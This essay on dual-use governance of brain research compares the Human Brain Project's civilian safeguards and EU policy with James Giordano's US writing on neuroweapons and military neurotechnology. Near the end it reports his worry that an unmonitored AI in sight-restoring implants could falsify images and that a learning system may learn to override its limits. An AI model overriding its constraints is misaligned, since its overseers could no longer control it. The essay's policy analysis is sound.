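The project clearly carried out the recommendation to review its own research, whatever the quality of the reviews. It also developed a teaching programme on responsible research, which began in 2020 and had 17 modules on subjects including dual use and misuse. According to the Human Brain Project's essay collection, the organisers had aimed for 150 participants and exceeded that by 70 per cent with six months still to go. Over 90 per cent of those who answered the feedback surveys were satisfied, but usually only about half of the participants answered, and their satisfaction does not show that anyone later changed an experiment.

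The HBP only partly solved the problem of how others would use its tools. Users of its neuromorphic services had to sign an agreement not to use them for dual-use-of-concern applications. The operators keep control of the computers, so they can in principle withdraw access if they discover a breach. The agreement's weak point is its wording, since people can disagree about what counts as "of concern".

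That kind of control is not available for the Neurorobotics Platform, the software that connects brain models to robots. The HBP released it under the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use, change and share a program. Guerrero reports that under those terms the team could not forbid military use or prevent misuse. The team put a disclaimer on its website and suggested a risk–benefit analysis and a change of policy. The EU promotes open access as part of responsible research, but providing it left the team unable to enforce another part of that approach, the prevention of misuse.

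Hardware raised a third difficulty. The University of Manchester's SpiNNaker boards, which imitate networks of neurons, had so far gone to outsiders only under a strict academic licence. But the boards were developed outside the HBP, under a contract with a British research council that contained no such restriction, so later buyers might not be restricted in this way.

The recommendation on military-funded partners had the least visible effect. Outside teams that applied to become partner projects had to complete an ethics form, and the HBP could select them only after its responsible-research staff had cleared the form. Guerrero describes no condition specific to military funding. Commercial plans received less scrutiny. The HBP's innovation team collected them from research groups without assessing their ethics, though it promised to alert the working group to material that could lead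 to harmful uses.

The division had meant to follow each Opinion with an action plan. The Human Brain Project's bibliography lists one for data protection but none for dual use, although the Manchester workshop had collected ideas for one. The working group seems to have taken the plan's place, which made it harder to check later whether the project had done what it set out to do.

### What EBRAINS inherited

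EBRAINS, the research infrastructure that succeeded the HBP, took over a statement of principles, some teaching material and the user agreement. An HBP task force that included people from the dual-use work prepared an ethics and society vision, which the EBRAINS board adopted. The task force also helped outline a permanent Ethics and Society Committee. In its account of the vision, EBRAINS commits itself to human rights and to anticipating the effects of its research. The account lists privacy, identity and discrimination among the problems ahead, but not military or intelligence use.

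The main difficulty was money. Work on ethics and society had a fixed share of the HBP's budget, but Guerrero found "hardly any resources" for continuing it after the project ended. EBRAINS acknowledged that it still had to find organisations and funders to help put the vision into practice.

The Human Brain Project's online tool on dual use of concern also survives, with an introductory quiz and a character who faces a dilemma. It is an odd legacy for a group that had resisted checklists and argued that no toolkit could cover the variety of problems in such a project. The quiz can introduce newcomers to the idea of harmful non-military uses, but it can't be used to question a team about its own software. Bernd Stahl and Lise Bitsch, who both held leading posts in the HBP's ethics work, acknowledged in a 2023 article that toolkits need institutional support to have a lasting effect.

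### European policy since the Opinion

There is no sign that the EU created the advisory body the division had proposed. Its concern about sensitive research has taken another form, research security, which aims to keep important knowledge away from hostile states. In a 2024 recommendation, the Council of the European Union warned that research collaborations could strengthen the armed forces and intelligence services of non-EU countries. It made universities, other research organisations and funders primarily responsible for their own international cooperation. According to a 2026 Council document, a conference of about 500 policymakers, experts and practitioners found much progress since then.

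Research security and the Opinion both address the risk that a foreign army might want a European result, but research security covers much less of what worried the HBP's ethicists. For example, it would not cover a European police force buying the alertness software in the invented example, because no knowledge would leave the EU.

The civil-only rule outlived the HBP. Horizon Europe, the research programme for 2021 to 2027, inherited it from Horizon 2020, and it remains the general rule in 2026, but political support for it has weakened. In June 2025, ERA Portal Austria (2025) reported that a group of experts advising the Commission had recommended "dual-use by design" for the next programme, which would bring in dual-use research and align it with the European Defence Fund. In their policy brief, *Making the most of EU research and innovation investments*, the experts argue that Europe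 needs such research for its economy and its defence in "a more dangerous and contested future".

Research ministers also support dual-use projects in Horizon Europe, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*. They asked for safeguards, including transparency, protection of research data and a clear separation of civilian and military objectives. Austria's minister, Eva-Maria Holzleitner, also wanted the next programme to include a strong component on preventing conflict and keeping the peace.

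The experts and the HBP's ethicists both found it hard to keep civilian and military research separate. The experts saw this as a reason to fund both together while managing the risks, whereas the ethicists wanted funders to look for harmful uses in both. If the next programme drops the civil-only rule, funders will lose a test that was narrow but easy to state, and they will need another way to decide which brain research not to support.

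## How does this compare with Giordano's writing on US governance?

In his papers for American readers, Giordano describes dual use much as he did in Europe, but his recommendations differ. The HBP's ethics division wanted to keep civilian research from doing harm, whereas Giordano and his American co-authors ask the US government to develop brain science for defence, watch what rival countries do with it and set ethical limits on its use. The disagreement was sharpest in 2021, when he and a co-author criticised the HBP's position on military use.

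### Military funding and Giordano's posts

The EU funded only civilian research in the HBP, but the US military has long funded brain science directly. Tennison and Moreno (2012), in *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security*, report that DARPA received about $240 million for cognitive neuroscience in the 2011 budget year, more than twice what the Army, Navy and Air Force received together. Nicholas Evans and Jonathan Moreno, in *When neuroscience leads to neuroweapons* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), put DARPA's share of the BRAIN Initiative's 2016 funding at a third.

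Giordano, a former naval officer, worked inside this system. He served on DARPA's advisory panel on neuroethics, legal and social issues, and held a biosecurity fellowship at US Special Operations Command. He also advised the Joint Staff, the Pentagon body that supports the country's most senior military officer, through its Strategic Multilayer Assessment programme. His biography in *Emerging Neuroscience and Technology (NeuroS/T)* (Giordano and DiEuliis, 2021), a paper for that programme, lists these posts. His co-author, Diane DiEuliis, researched biosecurity at the National Defense University and had earlier worked in the White House science office.

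### What US policy covers

American policy on dual-use research barely covers neurotechnology. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, replaced the policy on "dual-use research of concern", a label that the HBP's Opinion had adopted and widened. The new policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful, for instance by helping it spread or resist treatment. It also bars funding for life-science research in countries of concern, or by foreign institutions and individuals of concern.

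A scientist who altered a bacterial nerve toxin so that doctors could not detect it would probably break the first ban, because the policy counts toxins from living things as biological agents. Testing a brain implant or software for reading brain waves would not break that ban. Brain research can break the second ban, because the policy defines life sciences very broadly, but only because of where the research takes place or who does it. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves one of those countries, institutions or individuals, so the policy would hardly have applied to the HBP's brain simulations.

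Where the policy applies, an American researcher or university that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, whereas the HBP's working group relied on persuasion. Funding agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their detailed guidance.

In 2021, Giordano and DiEuliis pointed to the same gap, which the 2026 policy does not fill. They wrote that existing rules covered certain microbes, toxins and chemicals but left out devices and brain data.

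### The threats

The threats Giordano names have changed with events. *How Developments in Brain Science Afford Military Utility* (Giordano and DiEuliis, 2017), an April 2017 briefing for defence specialists, begins with two recent nerve-agent attacks, one using sarin in Syria and the other using VX to murder Kim Jong-nam, the North Korean leader's half-brother. In the white paper on intelligence operations from about the same time, Giordano and colleagues were mainly concerned with violent radical groups such as ISIS.

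*Redefining Neuroweapons* (DeFranco, DiEuliis and Giordano, 2020), an article in the National Defense University's journal, shifts the emphasis to new tools. It discusses gene editing, nanoparticles that carry substances into the brain, and "neurodata", meaning data about people's brains. It describes two ways to do harm with such data. An attacker could alter someone's medical records so that the person appears to have a psychiatric illness, which would affect how doctors, employers and courts treat them. Or an attacker could use genetic and brain data to design a weapon that works on a particular person or group.

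The 2021 paper is mostly about competition with China and Russia. Giordano and DiEuliis warn of a race in military brain science and list Chinese and Russian institutions as evidence. The list shows capacity for brain research but is little evidence of what the armed forces do with it. It includes China's main civilian science funder and several universities, and the Chinese research themes include pain, addiction, tumours and degenerative disease. A Chinese analyst could draw up a similar list of American medical schools.

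### What Giordano asks of the government

In the white paper, Giordano and colleagues propose a form of intelligence work they call NEURINT, short for neurocognitive intelligence. Analysts would study what people write online or how they behave under observation, use findings from brain science to estimate which mental processes were at work, and then choose messages likely to influence those people. The stated aim is to prevent violence, but the proposal also includes manipulating the psychological state of individuals or groups to gain an advantage in military operations. Specific methods were not yet fully developed, and the team asked for more research, but they pointed to early uses of similar approaches, such as a DARPA programme meant to guide dealings with extremist groups.

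In the paper, they promoted the military use of brain science but also called quite strongly for restraint. They proposed that any such tool be used only if its main purpose is to prevent war, it is the least harmful option against a realistic threat, and it meets the strictest international legal standards in force. They suspected that existing dual-use guidelines were inadequate and that research meant for warfare might need tighter regulation.

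DeFranco and two colleagues mainly ask for American research on how others could turn brain science into weapons, and for closer surveillance of foreign work. Analysts would follow university research, recruitment, funding, commercial products and military plans, as well as scientific papers. A permanent biosecurity programme would then keep revising its list of dangerous technologies. In a passage on export controls, they cite a 2017 report by the HBP's Foresight Lab, so the European work did reach an American defence journal.

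In 2021, Giordano and DiEuliis went further and wanted a "toolkit" for psychological operations and other military and intelligence missions, with the aim of maintaining American "hegemony in global influence operations". They recommended a national programme to coordinate government, universities and industry, defend against rivals and "develop methods to exploit competitors' gaps and weaknesses". Their recommendations did not repeat the white paper's three conditions. They discussed ethics mainly as something to negotiate with countries that have different values.

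One of their proposals was for the US and allied governments to set up dedicated institutes for defence work on the brain, so that universities whose rules forbid military research would not have to take part. This would suit a project like the HBP rather well.

### The biological and chemical weapons treaties

Giordano has argued for years that the two main treaties leave gaps. The published summary of the 2017 briefing refers to them only by citing a recent meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention as one reason to deal more rigorously with brain science that could become a weapon. The white paper on intelligence operations discusses neither treaty, though it includes a general condition about international law.

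*Redefining Neuroweapons* makes the detailed case. DeFranco and colleagues still consider the treaties important but think they mostly respond to weapons already used. In their view, the treaties do not account for brain devices used as weapons, for drugs and devices that improve soldiers' performance, or for new pathogens made by gene editing. A government could also evade the rules by paying biohackers, attracting scientists to a country with lax oversight, or describing its work as defensive. The 2021 paper adds that medical exemptions and commercial secrecy can hide military research.

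The argument is convincing for devices and data. A magnetic brain stimulator is not a chemical, a microbe or a toxin, so neither treaty restricts it. The argument is weaker for gene editing. DeFranco and colleagues expect modified microbes to allow "side-stepping" of the Biological Weapons Convention, but that treaty bans biological agents that have no peaceful justification, however they were made. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, defends the treaty on these grounds and argues that its focus on intent still covers gene editing and other new biotechnologies.

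Evans and Moreno also believe that chemical and biological neuroweapons are contrary to both treaties. They differ on the weak points, which they find in the Chemical Weapons Convention's exception for law enforcement and the biological treaty's lack of inspections. Neither they nor the NTI was replying to Giordano.

Giordano has since moved closer to them. In *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (December 2025), he accepted that the biological treaty is deliberately broad and not obsolete, and concentrated on how hard it is to check whether countries obey it. He proposed a regularly updated annex on new technologies, voluntary site visits by other countries' experts, common rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, clearer standards for national laws, and a permanent forum that includes companies and universities. Most of this concerns microbes. The paper mentions bioengineered devices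 that affect the mind only once, in a list of examples, and screening DNA orders would do nothing to control a brain stimulator. *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* (Giordano, 2026) again called for a modernised treaty.

### AI combined with neurotechnology

Giordano now directs the Center for Disruptive Technology and Future Warfare at the National Defense University, and much of his recent work concerns AI. In January 2026 he gave his personal views in *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026), an article carried by Marine Corps Times. It describes a $1.2 million project in which the US Air Force and the company Neurable are studying whether headphones that read brain waves can track service members' mental fitness.

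Giordano warned that forcing people to wear such devices could create a "very dystopian basis for behavioral control". He wanted wearers to give continuing consent, face no penalty for refusing, and have their data used only for their own well-being. An army would find these conditions hard to accept. Tennison and Moreno quote an account of US military law under which soldiers must accept medical interventions that make them fit for duty, and a commander might see the headphones as one of these interventions.

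Giordano raised a different problem with experimental implants that restore sight, in which AI turns camera images into signals for the brain and keeps adjusting them. He said that nobody monitors the AI, so it could delay an image, leave something out or show something false. An enemy could also hack it. Christopher Steele, whose organisation helped pay for a prototype, also worries about hacking but points to encryption and limits on how the AI can adapt. Giordano is less confident in such limits because a system that learns may learn to override them.

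Giordano remains open to security uses of these tools. In *Bioethics Chats*, an undated Hastings Center interview, he worries that treatments could be used to manipulate or coerce people. But he also suggests that brain scans, genetics and AI could improve surveillance of people whom the authorities consider a threat to public safety, given caution and strict oversight to avoid bias. Surveillance was among the main fears of the people the HBP consulted.

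He also writes about the military use of AI that imitates the brain, the area closest to the HBP's computing work. In an abstract in *Strategic Insights*, a series from INSS, his institute at the university, he warns that such systems could make decisions in ways that challenge ideas of predictability and accountability. Annett, Shook and Giordano (2025) argue in *Re-constructing and Construing the Warfighter* that humans should remain in command even as technology alters soldiers' brains and bodies.

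### How the European and American work compare

Giordano's writing on US governance has the same starting point as his European work. The 2021 paper for the Joint Staff defines dual use in almost the same terms as the Uppsala report of 2017, and refers readers to Giordano's chapter with Evers. In both his US and European work, he holds that researchers' good intentions do not determine how others will use their results, and he is concerned about biohackers. He and DiEuliis also object, much as the HBP's ethicists did, that the European Commission's definition does not specify which military uses are worrying.

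The first big difference is that EU funding ruled out military research for the HBP, whereas the American papers treat military use as a fact to plan for. In 2021 Giordano and DiEuliis were certain that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use brain science. The open questions, in their view, were when and how this would happen and whether the United States would be ready.

The Opinion does not specify whose citizens should be protected. The 2021 paper explicitly puts the United States and its allies first. In his comments on AI, Giordano also considers the individual soldier, whose interests may conflict with the army's. This concern for the person wearing the device is closer to the medical ethics of the Uppsala report than to the talk of hegemony.

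Oversight in the HBP was mostly internal, whereas Giordano's American papers give national government the leading role and assign much of the monitoring to people who study foreign laboratories. HBP scientists had to consider what might go wrong with their own work. Analysts in the programme that DeFranco and colleagues propose would mainly try to find out what other laboratories were planning. Giordano's 2025 proposals for peer review between countries and a forum with companies and universities are closer to the European approach.

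Openness poses the same problem for the HBP and for Giordano, and neither has solved it. The HBP published its tools and then found that it could not control all their users. Giordano and DiEuliis worry that rivals will exploit published results, but they also complain that other countries hide military work behind commercial secrecy. Evans and Moreno ask governments to disclose their brain research. They also argue against housing it in defence organisations, because military priorities tend to take over, whereas Giordano and DiEuliis propose defence institutes for it. Tennison and Moreno had offered one argument for keeping links with the military, which is that cutting them might drive the research underground, where the public could not hold anyone to account.

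In the HBP, ethical concerns could lead a team to change its research or restrict access to a service, whereas the American papers mostly use ethics to set conditions on military use. The clearest example is the white paper's three conditions, which would rule out some uses but presuppose that a government may use these tools.

### Do the two positions conflict?

The best evidence for a conflict is a passage in the 2021 paper where Giordano and DiEuliis write that an HBP task force had advocated keeping all the project's results out of military and intelligence use. They call this stance "pacifist" and object that NATO would lose the benefit while rivals could exploit the published work. They cite the 2017 Uppsala report, which Giordano co-wrote, as their source.

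Their account is harsher than Ulnicane's description of the 2018 Opinion, which recommended responsible use and only asked the project to consider conditions for partners with military funding. The objection is also overstated. NATO's researchers could read the HBP's publications as easily as Chinese researchers could, and the licence of the Neurorobotics Platform allowed military use. The agreement for the neuromorphic services did restrict harmful uses, but it did so for every user.

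A conflict appears even without that passage. The Opinion, which lists Giordano as an author, names intelligence gathering and the manipulation of emotional states as concerns. The NEURINT proposal, from about a year earlier, recommends developing tools for both. Calling these uses concerns does not forbid them, but it is at odds with recommending tools for them.

The other reading is that Giordano held one position and applied it under different rules, accepting a civilian limit in a civilian project and arguing for careful military use in a country that allows it. The white paper is the best support for this reading, since he wrote it with an HBP affiliation and put the prevention of war first among its conditions. It also cites a 2010 article he co-wrote, whose title calls for both "preparedness" and "an ethics of responsible action". In the Information Professionals Association's June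 2025 podcast *#226 James Giordano on Neurotechnology and Future Warfare*, he suggested that researchers study how neurotechnology, big data and AI together might help countries avoid war.

This second reading explains why he could work in both systems at once, and it fits the plan for separate defence institutes. But it doesn't explain the 2021 criticism, because someone who merely accepted that Europe had different rules would have no reason to object when a European project followed them. A preference for preventing war also doesn't lead naturally to a search for rivals' weaknesses, unless one assumes that American superiority keeps the peace. Giordano and DiEuliis seem to assume something like this, but they don't argue for it.

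The two bodies of work define dual use the same way but recommend different responses to it. Giordano was already arguing for military preparedness in 2010 and proposed NEURINT while he worked for the HBP, so a change of mind after he left doesn't fully explain the difference. But he wrote most of these texts with others, and the 2021 criticism is as much DiEuliis's as his.
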